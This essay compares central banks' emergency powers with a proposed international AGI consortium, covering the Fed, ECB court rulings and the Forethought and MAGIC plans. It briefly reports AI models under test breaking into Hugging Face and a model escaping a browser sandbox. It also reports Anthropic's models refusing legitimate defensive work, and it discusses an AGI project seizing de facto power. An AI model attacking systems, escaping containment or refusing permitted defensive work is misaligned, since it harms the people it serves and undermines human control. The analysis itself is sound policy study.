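Warsh's proposal is much less detailed. In a July 2025 interview, he said a new accord would let the Fed chair and the Treasury secretary tell markets their objective for the size of the Fed's balance sheet. The Treasury would set out its borrowing plans at the same time, according to National Mortgage News' *Warsh call for Fed-Treasury accord stirs debate in $30 trillion bond market*. Neither Warsh nor Bessent has said what else the accord might contain.

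A new accord could give the Treasury a say in the Fed's balance sheet, which the 1951 Accord put under the Fed's control. At a congressional hearing in March 2026, Lacker recommended that the Fed buy only short-term Treasuries, so that the Treasury alone would decide how much long-term debt investors held. Some former Fed officials worry that this would give the Treasury a veto over quantitative easing. Lacker himself warned in May that a bad agreement could let the Treasury use the Fed's balance sheet to bypass Congress. William English, a former senior Fed economist, doubts that the Fed and the Treasury need a formal agreement, since they already share information about their plans.

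By late November 2026, they had not announced one. In June, the Fed's policy committee reaffirmed that it would keep banks amply supplied with reserves, as Reuters' *Fed's Warsh flags new tasks forces to study Fed operations* (2026) reported.

Some observers think the two sides have an unspoken agreement instead. In August, after long-term interest rates rose sharply, Bessent announced that the Treasury would buy back some of its long-term bonds, and Warsh gave a speech that sounded tough on inflation. Brooks (2026), in *The New Treasury-Fed Accord Takes Shape*, interpreted the speech as part of a joint effort to hold down the government's borrowing costs and doubted that it signaled an increase in the Fed's rate. The American Conservative's *At Jackson Hole, Warsh Set Up a Potential Showdown With Trump* drew the opposite conclusion, because Warsh had asked for market prices "as unfiltered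 as possible" and the buybacks were distorting them. The Fed raised its rate in September, which counts against Brooks, though one increase does not settle the matter.

### The Dodd-Frank Act

Congress had already set firmer limits in law. The Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010 allows the Fed to use section 13(3) only for programs with broad eligibility, so it can no longer lend to a single chosen firm. The Fed may not lend to insolvent borrowers, and the Treasury secretary must approve every program in advance. The Fed must also report to Congress within seven days of authorizing a program, and every 30 days after that.

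These terms would have prevented the Fed from financing Bear Stearns's mortgage assets or giving AIG its own credit line. They still leave some room for evasion, because the Fed decided in 2015 that a program was broad enough if at least five firms could use it. It could conceivably open a program to five firms when only one needed it. However, its rules forbid programs meant to save particular firms from bankruptcy.

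Congress also gave the job it was taking from the Federal Reserve to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). The FDIC can now wind up a failing financial company, with the Treasury secretary's approval and money borrowed from the Treasury. It repays the money by selling the company's assets and, if necessary, charging other large financial firms. This makes the ban on single-firm rescues much less dangerous than it would have been in 2008. But the FDIC had not used the new procedure by the end of 2025, so nobody knows whether it would calm a panic or whether officials would dare to use it.

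### The lending programs of 2020

The pandemic was the first big test of the new section 13(3). On 23 March 2020, the Fed announced that it would buy corporate bonds, with the Treasury taking the first losses. Four days later, Congress passed the CARES Act, which gave the Treasury at least $454 billion to back Fed lending. Congress also directed the Treasury secretary to seek programs for mid-sized businesses and for states and cities.

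| Program | Treasury backing, $ billion | Lending limit, $ billion | Amount used, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate bonds | 75 | 750 | about 14 |
| States and cities | 35 | 500 | about 6.6 |
| Mid-sized businesses and nonprofits | 75 | 600 | about 17.5 |

If the business program had lent its full $600 billion and lost $60 billion, the Treasury would have borne the whole loss. The Fed would have lost money only after losses passed $75 billion.

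The programs reached borrowers that the Fed had not helped in 2008, including the state of Illinois and New York's public transport authority, the only two users of the program for states and cities. Fed officials had to decide which places qualified. They began with cities of more than a million people and counties of more than two million, then lowered the thresholds to 250,000 and 500,000 after complaints. Legislators normally make this kind of choice about who gets federal help.

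The new law therefore narrowed the Fed's power to rescue single firms, but it did not stop the Fed from lending to new parts of the economy. It mainly added democratic approval. In 2020, the Treasury secretary approved each program, and Congress approved the money and named some of the groups it wanted to help. None of this happened before the Fed lent to Bear Stearns. But Congress voted on the corporate bond purchases only after the Fed had announced them, and it left most of the important terms to officials.

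Plosser thinks the Treasury could have run these programs itself. His example is the Paycheck Protection Program, through which the Small Business Administration guaranteed bank loans to small firms. Applications opened a week after Congress passed the CARES Act, which shows that elected government can move quickly. But the program also relied on the Fed, which used section 13(3) to lend tens of billions of dollars to the banks and other lenders that made the loans.

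The Treasury and Congress also ended the programs. In November 2020, Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin refused to extend those that relied on CARES Act money, although Fed Chair Jerome Powell wanted to keep them. In December, Congress took back $429 billion and barred the Fed and the Treasury from reviving most of the same programs without its consent. Plosser could find no effect on the economy from ending the programs. But markets were already calm by then, so this is weak evidence of what would happen if a Treasury secretary refused to approve a program during a panic.

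The Dodd-Frank limits also did not cover the Fed's largest intervention in private credit, because they applied to emergency lending, the power that had caused the most anger in 2008. The Fed bought about $1.1 trillion of mortgage bonds between January 2020 and September 2021 under section 14, which does not require the Treasury's approval. It kept adding to its holdings until March 2022, more than a year after the emergency lending ended.

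### The European courts

The Starr case showed that American courts may never decide whether a rescue was legal. European courts did rule on that question, partly because the German Constitutional Court lets citizens argue that European bodies have taken powers German voters never gave them.

#### Gauweiler

Peter Gauweiler, a conservative member of the German parliament, was among those who challenged Outright Monetary Transactions, the ECB's 2012 offer to buy the bonds of governments under pressure. In January 2014, Germany's constitutional court said that the offer probably exceeded the ECB's powers, and for the first time it asked the European Court of Justice for a ruling.

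The European court upheld the program in June 2015. It looked at the program's aim and means to decide whether it was monetary policy. The ECB was trying to make its interest rate work across the euro area, and buying bonds from investors was an ordinary tool for that purpose. The program could still be monetary policy even if it also helped keep the euro area together.

The judges did require the ECB to keep investors uncertain about whether it will buy a new bond, for instance by waiting for some time after a government issues it. If investors know that the ECB will buy the bond, they can safely lend to the government and then sell the bond to the ECB, which is hardly different from the ECB lending directly. The German court accepted the ruling in 2016.

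#### Weiss

The Weiss case concerned the much larger purchases of government bonds that the ECB began in 2015 to raise inflation. The European court approved them in December 2018, partly because of safeguards such as buying no more than about a third of any government's bonds and dividing purchases among countries according to their shares in the ECB's capital.

On 5 May 2020, the German court refused to follow that judgment. It ruled by seven votes to one that the ECB had not shown its purchases to be proportionate, because it had not weighed their benefits against their effects on savers, house prices and weak companies. It also ruled that the European judges had exceeded their powers by reviewing proportionality so lightly. The Bundesbank would have to stop taking part in the purchases unless the ECB showed within three months that they were proportionate.

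The ECB already had much of the necessary analysis. Its Governing Council discussed proportionality in June and published a summary, and the Bundesbank passed other ECB documents to the German government and parliament. On 2 July, parliament voted that this was enough. The Bundesbank never stopped buying bonds, and in 2021 the German court rejected requests to enforce its ruling further.

The ruling made the ECB give better reasons, and in 2021 the ECB promised to assess the proportionality of its measures systematically. But the ruling did not reduce the purchases, which had already passed €2 trillion, and it did not cover the ECB's new pandemic program. The ECB had found the one-third limit inconvenient and exempted that program from it in March 2020, although this safeguard had reassured the European judges in 2018.

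Judges also work too slowly to control a central bank in an emergency. The European court approved the 2012 program almost three years after the ECB announced it, and the German ruling came more than five years after the 2015 purchases began. If either court had declared a program illegal during a panic, it might have set off the crisis the ECB was trying to prevent, so judges have a strong reason to defer to the bank.

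### Tucker's principles for delegation

Tucker wants legislators to settle most of these questions before a crisis. He set out principles for giving power to independent bodies in *Unelected Power* and later summarized them in his paper on monetary regimes.

Elected representatives should give the body clear goals that outsiders can check. Outsiders can check an inflation target much more easily than a goal of financial stability. No published goal covered the ECB's 2011 demands to Italy, so outsiders had nothing to check them against.

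The body should also not have to make big distributional choices or value judgments for society. This rule cannot exclude every action with winners and losers, because even raising interest rates hurts borrowers and helps savers. It works better against choices a central bank could leave to somebody else, such as which cities may borrow or whether to spare a bank's bondholders.

Tucker wants legislators to spell out in advance how far, if at all, the body's powers would expand in an emergency, and to make sure that any expansion does not compromise its main task. Section 13(3) met only part of this test in 2008, because Congress had granted the power long before but set few limits on it, though Dodd-Frank later added some.

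Tucker accepts that nobody can foresee every emergency and that the officials who apply a rule will interpret it under pressure. He asks independent bodies to publish how they plan to use their discretion, and his last principle is that they should practice self-restraint, which no law can guarantee.

### Treasury indemnities

When the Bank of England set up the Asset Purchase Facility in 2009 to buy bonds, Britain's Treasury promised to cover the facility's losses. In return for this indemnity, the Treasury receives any profits, and the Chancellor must approve increases in the facility's maximum size.

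The indemnity puts the risk on the elected government's books from the start. By 2022, the facility had paid the Treasury about £124 billion. Then interest rates rose, the facility began to make losses, and the Treasury had to pay the Bank tens of billions of pounds a year. The Fed has no such indemnity, and its similar losses only reduce its later payments to the Treasury. Taxpayers bear the cost in both countries, but it is much easier to see in Britain.

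*Building the bridge between authorities*, a 2026 opinion piece by Biagio Bossone for the central banking think tank OMFIF, presents the British indemnity as a model for open cooperation. He wants governments and central banks to agree on their terms in normal times, publish them, and set dates or events that end a joint operation. The Bank of England's gilt purchases in 2022 support setting the end in advance, since the Bank kept to its deadline.

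But an indemnity does not let the government control how much it pays. The Bank of England decides how quickly to sell its bonds, and the Treasury pays for any losses on the sales. If the Treasury took over that decision to save money, it would gain influence over monetary policy. An indemnity can also make a central bank bolder, because its finances are no longer at risk.

### When a ban would be dangerous

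As the earlier numerical game showed, a strict ban is risky because it helps only if the government can act. The best rules reduce that risk by preparing another body to act, or by letting the central bank act first and requiring elected officials to take over.

Dodd-Frank gives the job of handling a single failing firm to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, at least on paper. A fund like the one in the CARES Act would serve the same purpose for wider lending if Congress created it before a crisis. Legislators may not want to set aside hundreds of billions of dollars for unpopular borrowers, but they could decide in advance who may draw on the money and who takes the first losses.

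Plosser's deadlines are safer than a ban because they allow help in the first few weeks, when only the central bank may be able to provide it. They would be safer still if a refusal by Congress stopped new lending but let the Fed hold its existing assets until they matured. Congress would then have less power to undo a rescue, but a failed vote would not force the Fed to sell assets at panic prices.

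Requiring Treasury approval eases the dilemma less than it seems to. It makes an elected government responsible for the decision, but it also lets one official block help when nobody else can act. The secretary might refuse because the rescue is a bad idea, or because it would be unpopular just before an election.

Clear limits can also help a central bank resist requests. In December 2008, Senator Chris Dodd asked the Fed to lend to the failing American carmakers. Bernanke refused, citing the Federal Reserve Act, but Plosser notes that the rescues of Bear Stearns and AIG had weakened his case. The Treasury then lent to General Motors and Chrysler from money Congress had approved in October. Bernanke could refuse without leaving the companies to collapse because another part of government had the means to help them.

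Dollar swap lines are harder to restrict. Banning them would be reckless, because no other body can create dollars. Congress could instead ask the Fed to publish the tests a country must pass, report each line promptly and set an end date that only a new public decision could extend.

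## Whether an AI consortium would face the same pull

Only the Fed can create dollars, so in 2008 it had to choose which countries to help. An AI consortium might face a similar choice if its systems could do something in an emergency that nobody else's could. No such consortium exists, but researchers have described two in enough detail to compare with the central banks.

### The main proposals

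The fuller plan is in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) from Forethought, a research group that studies how society should handle very advanced AI. The author uses "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean AI that can do essentially all the economically useful work that people do, and more cheaply. The author calls the plan's details "almost certainly off-base" but gives them so that others can find the mistakes.

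The plan is called "Intelsat for AGI" after the organization that governments set up in 1964 to run communications satellites. Its stated aim is to build advanced AI "for the benefit of all humanity" and to stop anyone from using AI in destructive or destabilizing ways. The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to the supply of advanced chips. Other countries, including China, could join by buying a stake.

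Votes would be based on ownership. The United States would own 52%, and the other eight founders would share 15%. Countries that obeyed the project's limits on training would share another 10%. Other governments and companies could buy the remaining 23%, but companies would get no vote.

The United States could therefore settle most questions alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. If every share carried a vote, the nine founders together would have 67%, barely enough, and nothing major could pass without the United States. Any four founders could also block a major decision by withholding their agreement. But the draft treaty attached to the plan requires only two-thirds of the votes.

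Members would agree not to train frontier models outside the project. The draft treaty sets the limit at 10²⁷ floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps a computer performs while training a model. To exceed it, a developer would need the project's approval and would have to accept checks that the new model could not automate much AI research. Outside countries that kept to the limit would get cheap but restricted access to the project's models. Countries that broke it would lose all AI-related trade with the members.

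Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis had already proposed a stricter body in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023). MAGIC would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its scientists would work in a highly secure facility, on computers not connected to the internet. Hausenloy and colleagues leave aside whether governments would agree to this.

| | Intelsat for AGI | MAGIC |
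|---|---|---|
| Aim | Develop advanced AI for everyone's benefit and prevent destructive uses | Develop advanced AI as safely as possible |
| Members | Nine founders, with others buying in | Any country that signs the treaty, perhaps led by the United States and China |
| Who builds the systems | One or more companies under contract | The consortium's own scientists |
| Training elsewhere | Needs approval above 10²⁷ FLOP | Illegal above about 10²⁴ FLOP |
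| Who uses the systems | Members and complying outsiders | The scientists at first, and perhaps member states later |

Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) noted that no international organization ran a frontier AGI project and no national government was publicly known to run one. Diplomacy in 2026 has been about rules for AI companies. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* reported in July that Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, wanted an industry-funded body to test models before release. In September, 22 political leaders asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards and verify compliance. According to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign, and the statement created no new agency.

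On 9 November, France announced that seven companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had signed a text on independent testing and incident reports. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) found no timetable or sanctions in the announcement. None of these initiatives would have governments build AI together.

### The argument in five premises

The case that an emergency would draw a consortium into governing rests on five premises:

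1. The consortium has a duty that the emergency engages.
2. It alone holds a tool that would help.
3. The authorities properly responsible are blocked or prefer to wait.
4. People would blame the consortium for doing nothing.
5. Its founding text leaves it room to act.

If all five conditions hold, the consortium takes on an emergency role that its ordinary mandate does not clearly give it. Roughly the same conditions drew central banks into rescue work.

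Nobody seems to have made this full argument about an AI body in print. *Independent AGI Safety Companies*, a proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum, comes fairly close. It would give government-funded AI safety bodies an independence charter "similar to central banks", but it makes the comparison to discuss protection from day-to-day politics, not mandates that grow. *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026) reports that Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, who used to run the central banks of Canada and England, has proposed a global "technology stability" body. The name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which he once chaired, but the new body would help set norms.

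The wording of Forethought's plan is good evidence that the consortium would have room to act, and some evidence that it would have a duty to. The consortium would not hold a unique tool today, though a training ban could give it one. The premises about what governments and the public would do are mostly conjecture.

### A duty to help

Central banks felt obliged to act because the law gave them a goal that the crisis threatened. Forethought's stated aim could have a similar effect. If attackers used AI to shut down hospitals, that would be one of the destructive applications the project was supposed to prevent, and officials who withheld a remedy would struggle to explain how doing so benefited humanity.

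But an aim is weaker than a legal duty. The draft treaty describes the purpose more narrowly, as building "safe, secure and beneficial AGI". Its obligations fall on member countries, which must contribute to the project and respect the training limit. The project's position might be much like the Fed's under section 13(3), which allowed emergency loans but didn't require them.

The project's ordinary business could strengthen the sense of duty. In podcast notes, Forethought presents the Intelsat model as a way to treat AGI as commercial infrastructure rather than as a weapon or science project. An organization that routinely sold AI services to hospitals would find it hard to claim that it had no responsibility to protect them.

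A mandate for research alone would give officials a much better excuse for not helping. *Taking control* (2023), a policy paper that also recommends MAGIC, would give it an "exclusive mandate to conduct critical Frontier AI research". Getting criminals out of hospital computers is not research, so MAGIC's officials could decline without neglecting their task. They would also have a reason to decline, because Hausenloy and colleagues want MAGIC to build systems as safely as possible and to check its results before releasing them. Rushing out an untested system would go against the consortium's main purpose.

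Even a consortium with a research mandate might stretch it. The ECB's main goal was price stability, and Draghi used that goal to justify an offer to buy government bonds without a fixed limit. *Taking control* proposes that MAGIC's researchers study how to control very powerful AI. If an AI system had escaped its developer and was attacking hospitals on its own, they could argue with some justification that stopping it was part of their work. They would have a much weaker argument for stepping in against an attack by ordinary criminals.

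### Would it be the only one able to help?

Today, a consortium would be one of several organizations with powerful AI. Private companies compete to build the most capable models, and developers also release open models, which anyone can download and run.

This mattered in July 2026, when OpenAI models undergoing tests broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Hugging Face tried to fight the attack with Anthropic's models, which refused because they were too cautious. Hugging Face then used an open Chinese model.

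So a defender can sometimes manage without the most restricted systems, though stopping a stronger attack might have required a better model. TechCentral describes the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Zhipu AI as approaching frontier abilities. Zhipu's founder argues that broad access makes the world safer.

How long the consortium's tool stayed unique would depend on how quickly open models matched the best closed ones. If that took nine months, for example, the consortium would be the only one with each new ability for at most nine months. Governments could turn to someone else in an emergency that called for an older ability.

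However, few governments could turn to a system of their own. In *The Moonshot*, a commentary on AI policy, Leicht (2026) says that middle powers have failed for years to get close to the frontier. They would still depend on foreign companies or on whatever models they could download.

#### What a training ban would change

A training ban would remove many of the alternatives. Forethought wants the project to have at least a short monopoly on AGI, partly so that it can slow down when the work becomes dangerous. The project would also fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt. Bostrom doubts that international organizations can run a competitive AGI project, and if he is right, the consortium's lead would depend even more on the ban.

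The ban could not recall open models that people had already downloaded. But if outsiders could not train much better ones, those models would fall further behind each year. A company in Hugging Face's position might eventually find that no open model was good enough and that it would have to turn to the consortium. The consortium's monopoly would come partly from law, as a central bank's does. The ban would make the world safer in some ways, but it would also create the dependence that pulled central banks into new roles.

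A fixed limit would weaken as training methods improved. Suppose developers learn each year to get the same result with a third of the computing. After three years, a run at the limit of 10²⁷ FLOP would produce a model that would have needed 27 times as much computing at the start. Hausenloy and colleagues propose lowering the limit over time to keep up.

That might not be possible if progress were very fast. Forethought considers a scenario in which training becomes 100,000 times more efficient within a year. A model that had needed 10²⁷ FLOP would then need only 10²², so inspectors would have to find much smaller runs. Countries that refused to join could also keep training, although the members would try to deny them advanced chips.

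#### Intelligence from many systems

A limit on single training runs might miss its target completely if advanced AI came from many systems working together. *The gathering swarm* (Gharbawi, 2025), a post on a blog for Bank of England staff, suggests that this route to advanced AI is more plausible than the usual picture of one powerful machine. Specialized agents might together become generally intelligent, much as ants complete complex engineering work without direction.

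A hundred models that each took 10²⁶ FLOP to train would use ten times Forethought's limit in total, but each would be legal. If a network of such models became the most capable AI in the world, the consortium might not own any of it.

Gharbawi presents this as a hypothesis and accepts that today's examples lack the agency that general intelligence would need. One of his examples, AlphaStar, plays the strategy game StarCraft II at an expert level by combining several specialized agents, but a single company, DeepMind, built them all. A consortium could own a network too, so his hypothesis makes it less certain that the consortium would have a unique tool, but doesn't rule it out.

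### Would governments leave the work to it?

Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress towards global rules may become politically possible only in a crisis. In August 2026 Bailey, who runs the Bank of England and chairs the Financial Stability Board, warned that many countries had no system for managing the release of advanced AI, according to The Business Times' *AI-driven cyber risk is top concern for global financial stability, watchdog says*. Both suggest that governments would be unprepared for an emergency, but both concern rules for AI, and a government without such rules can still send engineers to its hospitals.

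Some governments can also act on AI very fast. In mid-2026, the US government shut down Fable 5, then the leading model, over a weekend. Leicht says officials were worried about cybersecurity at home and used export controls because they had no stronger tool ready. The Treasury improvised in much the same way in 2008, when it used a fund meant for steadying the dollar to guarantee money market funds. But it is easier for a government to shut down a model quickly than to provide a system that nobody has built yet.

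If the consortium's system were the only way to stop an attack, ministers who asked for it would not be avoiding a decision, because they would have no other remedy. They would have had their chance to put off acting years earlier, when they decided how much to spend on security.

Suppose an attack would cost a country 1,000 and has a 5% chance of happening each year, for an expected annual loss of 50. Better security would prevent the attack and cost 30 a year, so it is worth buying. If the government expects the consortium to limit the damage to 400, its expected loss without the security falls to 20, and it doesn't buy the security. But a large attack may hit many countries at once. If the consortium can reach only half of them in time, each country's expected loss is 35, and the government should have bought the security.

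Banks that expect a rescue have a similar reason to take too much risk. Whether governments would behave like this is conjecture, because they do not yet have a consortium to rely on.

### Would people blame it for doing nothing?

People can blame a central bank for a panic partly because they know it can create money. A consortium's abilities might be secret. Hausenloy and colleagues want MAGIC's scientists to work in separate groups and sign agreements that make disclosure punishable by prison, so voters might never learn that the consortium could have stopped an attack. The member governments would be more likely to know and could press it in private.

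Officials would also risk blame for helping. If they released a system to protect hospitals and attackers stole it, they would have failed at the task governments created the consortium to do. A body that wants to be known for safety might prefer not to help. Its staff would have good reason to protect that reputation if Alesina and Tabellini are right about what officials want.

Companies already face some pressure to help. OpenAI's Daybreak program gives approved organizations access to the company's models for security work, and OpenAI expanded it in August 2026. In ITPro's *OpenAI has paused work on its Astra AI model*, a specialist at the security firm Illumio said one part of the expanded program fixed the gap that had left Hugging Face's staff unable to use frontier models. His comment shows that defenders notice when they can't use a helpful tool, but it is weak evidence that the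 public would blame an international body.

### Room in the founding text

Forethought's plan leaves room for an emergency role. Its aim covers almost any large harm that involves AI, and its list of major decisions does not mention emergencies. Officials could treat a rescue as ordinary business, which the United States could approve with its 52% of the votes, or as the deployment of a model, which would need two-thirds.

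The members could also amend the treaty by a two-thirds vote, whereas changing the ECB's treaty required every member state to agree. The arrangement would be temporary, and members would have to agree on a permanent one within five years of the arrival of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. Waiting makes sense if people will understand AGI better by then, but in the meantime it could leave officials to work out the limits of their own powers under pressure.

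Governments might write a stricter treaty. Mabbett and Schelkle expect divided politicians to limit a central bank in advance, and the members of an AI consortium would have at least as much reason to distrust one another. MAGIC's research mandate and isolated computers would leave less room for discretion than Forethought's plan. But Hausenloy and colleagues do not draft the detailed rules, so it is unclear what exceptions a final treaty would contain.

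### Power without an emergency

A consortium might end up governing even if none of these premises holds. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that the first AGI project could become a world government in practice, even if nobody asked it for help.

The project's board would control how its AI behaved by setting the rules it had to follow. If the AI then helped build much better versions of itself, the project could gain an overwhelming technical and military advantage before anyone could respond. The board would then decide what happened next, including whether to give power back to other governments.

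Central banks took on new tasks because governments could not or would not act, whereas a project with this much power would govern because nobody could stop it. A more active parliament might have kept the ECB out of Italian pension policy, but a parliament could do little against a body able to disarm every army. Forethought thinks a private company is less likely to reach this position than a group of governments, because the company's own government could take it over.

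The argument depends on progress that is very fast, lasts a long time and stays mostly inside one project. Forethought says nobody knows whether this will happen. The argument from emergencies requires much less, because a modest lead would be enough if it mattered on the day of an attack.

### An attack on hospitals

Suppose all five premises hold. Attackers use an unknown flaw to shut down hospital computers in three countries, and only the consortium's system can remove the attackers. It can restore only 100 hospitals a day because staff have to supervise each repair.

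Country A, the consortium's largest member, has 300 affected hospitals. Its backup procedures are good, so the attack kills only two patients a day for every 100 hospitals still down. Country B, a smaller member, has 100 affected hospitals and loses six patients a day. Country C, which is not a member, has 100 affected hospitals with no backups and loses ten patients a day. The table shows the deaths if each group of 100 hospitals reopens at the end of a day.

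| Order of help | Deaths in A | Deaths in B | Deaths in C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-hit hospitals first: C, B, A | 24 | 12 | 10 | 46 |
| Members first, starting with the worst hit: B, A, C | 18 | 6 | 50 | 74 |
| Largest member first: A, B, C | 12 | 24 | 50 | 86 |

Helping the worst-hit hospitals first saves the most lives. But A's government would have to tell its voters that 12 more people in their country had died who could have been saved, while a body they largely paid for was saving foreigners. Engineers can calculate the numbers in the table, but they have no technical way to decide how much A's contribution should count, or whether C should wait because its government neglected backups.

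Under Forethought's plan, the order might depend on how officials classified the decision. If it was ordinary business and A held 52% of the votes, A could put itself first. If it was a deployment decision, A would need support from other members, but it could still block any order it disliked. C would have little or no say. If C had lost AI-related trade for breaking the training limit, officials would also have to decide whether that trade included emergency help.

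When the Fed chose which countries would get swap lines, it partly considered how important they were to the United States and how sound their policies were. A consortium might similarly favor countries whose infected networks threatened others and which had kept up their own defenses. Those tests could easily leave C until last, even though they sound neutral.

The consortium would face a harsher choice than the Fed in one respect. The Fed could create more dollars, so a swap line for Iceland would not have reduced the amount available to South Korea. But each hospital the consortium restored in A would mean one fewer restored in C that day.

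The conflict would mostly disappear if the remedy were software that any hospital could install. Hausenloy and colleagues point out that sharing information with one more country costs little or nothing. But attackers could study the software too and target whichever hospitals were slowest to install it.

A consortium could also leave part of the choice to others, as the Fed did when it let foreign central banks choose the local borrowers. The consortium could give each country's cybersecurity agency a share of its capacity and let the agency decide which hospitals to restore first. It would still have to decide the size of each share.

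The consortium would also have to decide what to ask for in return. It could require hospitals to install security updates, which would protect the repairs much as collateral protects a lender. But because C's government would be desperate, the consortium could also ask it to accept the training ban or let inspectors into its data centers. Both demands might make the world safer, and ECB officials could have defended much of their letter to Italy on similar grounds.

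### OpenAI's limits on Astra

OpenAI has already had to decide who may use a scarce and dangerous AI tool. On 1 September 2026, it announced that its next model, Astra, had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity under its own safety policy. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. In one test, it broke out of a browser's protected area and ran commands on the computer itself.

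Defenders can use this ability to find and repair flaws, and attackers can use it to break in. OpenAI therefore planned to release Astra but initially limit its most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) also reported. According to Forlini, the group included the US government and companies in OpenAI's trusted access program, but OpenAI would not name the companies. It intended to give more defenders access once it was confident that the benefits outweighed the risk of misuse.

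Such limits can make a large difference to what users get. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported test results for an earlier, less capable group of models. The specialist version responded to 95% of requests for advanced cyber work, the version for OpenAI's broader group of approved defenders to 2%, and the ordinary version to 1.5%. A hospital's security team could have been approved and still received almost no extra help with such work.

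The Fed chose which central banks could use its swap lines, and OpenAI likewise chose who could use its tool. OpenAI's stated aim, ITPro reported, is to equip "trusted defenders everywhere", but the company decides whom to trust. The Fed at least announced which central banks had swap lines.

OpenAI, however, is a company rather than a consortium. It has no treaty obligation to protect hospitals, and it has commercial reasons to help them. Forlini reports that it considers defensive cybersecurity a critical source of revenue. Other companies also have models useful for this work. The Astra case is good evidence that the holder of a dangerous tool has to ration it even before an emergency, but it is not evidence that an international body would take over work that governments had neglected.

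Governments have also rationed advanced AI, sometimes by nationality. The US administration at one point restricted Anthropic's Mythos model to US nationals, according to The Business Times. When it shut down Fable 5, American allies lost access too, and Leicht believes officials had not seriously considered the effect on them. In Forethought's consortium, the US government would hold 52% of the votes. Other members could stop it from putting American hospitals first only if the treaty made the choice of whom to help first a major decision.

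## Where the comparison breaks down

The United States could outvote all the other governments combined in Forethought's consortium, whereas no single government can do so at the ECB. This is one of six differences between central banks and an AI consortium that affect the argument. Some would make the consortium less likely to end up governing, and others would make it more likely. The American majority would mainly change who governed.

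### Who gives the orders

According to Tucker, central bankers are protected from everyday politics because they control their own tools, have secure jobs and do not need elected officials to approve their budget each year. The consortium's officials might have much less protection, because Forethought would place them under a board of governors with a representative from every country that held more than 1% of the investment.

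Tucker's theory would apply only in part to a consortium run by governments. A finance minister can leave a rescue to the central bank by doing nothing, because the bank's officials decide for themselves whether to act. In the consortium, some governments would have to vote for the rescue. Officials would therefore be less likely to gradually start governing on their own. The more likely danger is that member governments would use the consortium to do things their own parliaments would refuse to approve.

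Other international bodies have done something similar. *International authority and the emergency problematique* (Kreuder-Sonnen, 2019) studies "authority leaps", in which an organization suddenly takes on new powers in a crisis. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the UN Security Council imposed lasting counter-terrorism duties on every country, and critics later argued that the UN Charter gave the Council no power to legislate. The Council's permanent members gained the most from this and could veto any attempt to reverse it. In the euro crisis, Kreuder-Sonnen argues, creditor governments led by Germany used the troika to press for austerity elsewhere.

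His counterexample is the World Health Organization. During the 2003 SARS outbreak, its staff warned travelers to avoid ten areas in Canada, China, Hong Kong and Taiwan without their governments' agreement, and he found no sign that any member state had asked for this. But the warnings did not harm other powerful countries. Three chosen cases cannot show how often member states take the lead, though they suggest that officials rarely achieve much when they oppose the strongest members.

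The ECB's treaty gave it some protection, because no government could rewrite its mandate without the consent of all the others. Forethought's draft treaty allows amendments by two-thirds of the votes, and the United States might hold that many on its own. Companies can buy up to 23% of the shares but have no vote. If they bought the full 23% and only countries' shares counted, the United States would have 52 of the 77 votes, or 67.5%.

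The plan has other protections against American control. If technically possible, the project would encrypt its models and divide them among the founders, and six of the nine would have to agree before anyone could unlock them. All the founders' leaders would have access to switches that could shut down the data centers, half of which would be in the United States. Limits on the AI's rules should prevent it from being loyal to one country.

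The best reply to this difference is that the ECB was less separate from governments than its legal form suggests. Kreuder-Sonnen notes that most euro-area governments, including Germany's, privately supported its bond purchases. Even so, Bailey warns that a central bank closely aligned with one political movement would lose the reason for its independence. A consortium in which one government held most of the votes would have trouble claiming to be independent from the start.

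### A tool for almost everything

A central bank can create money and exchange it for assets, but it relies on others for most other work. If a country's tax office stopped functioning, the central bank might be able to keep money flowing for a while, but someone else would have to repair the office. A consortium with AGI might be able to assess the taxes itself.

The consortium would face stronger pressure to go beyond its mandate than central banks did, because governments would turn to it in many more kinds of emergency. It could also replace a failing public body as well as keep it going. After a few years, the government might no longer have the staff to take the work back.

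The consortium would also be hard to limit by subject. Tucker would give an independent body several missions only if they were intrinsically connected, if combining them produced materially better results, and if each had its own goal that outsiders could check. Very different tasks look connected when the same AI system can do them all.

Money, like AI, is a general tool. A government can turn it into vaccines, soldiers' wages or flood defenses, so whoever creates money already influences almost everything. But ministers still choose what to buy, and civil servants and companies do the work. Any of them can object or refuse, and an AI system that did the work itself would remove many of them.

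The law would still set some limits. A tax bill from the consortium would have no force unless a government adopted it, so the consortium could run the tax office without having the right to tax. That distinction might matter little in practice if no official understood the calculations well enough to question them.

### Checking what is safe and beneficial

The public would find it much harder to check whether a consortium had met its goals than whether a central bank had met its inflation target, even though Forethought defines the goals in its draft treaty. "Safe" models have been tested extensively to minimize the risk of losing control of them, and cannot help rogue actors carry out catastrophic plans. Nobody can steal "secure" models, even through a cyberattack by a foreign state. "Beneficial" AGI helps people reason, cooperate and live longer, happier lives.

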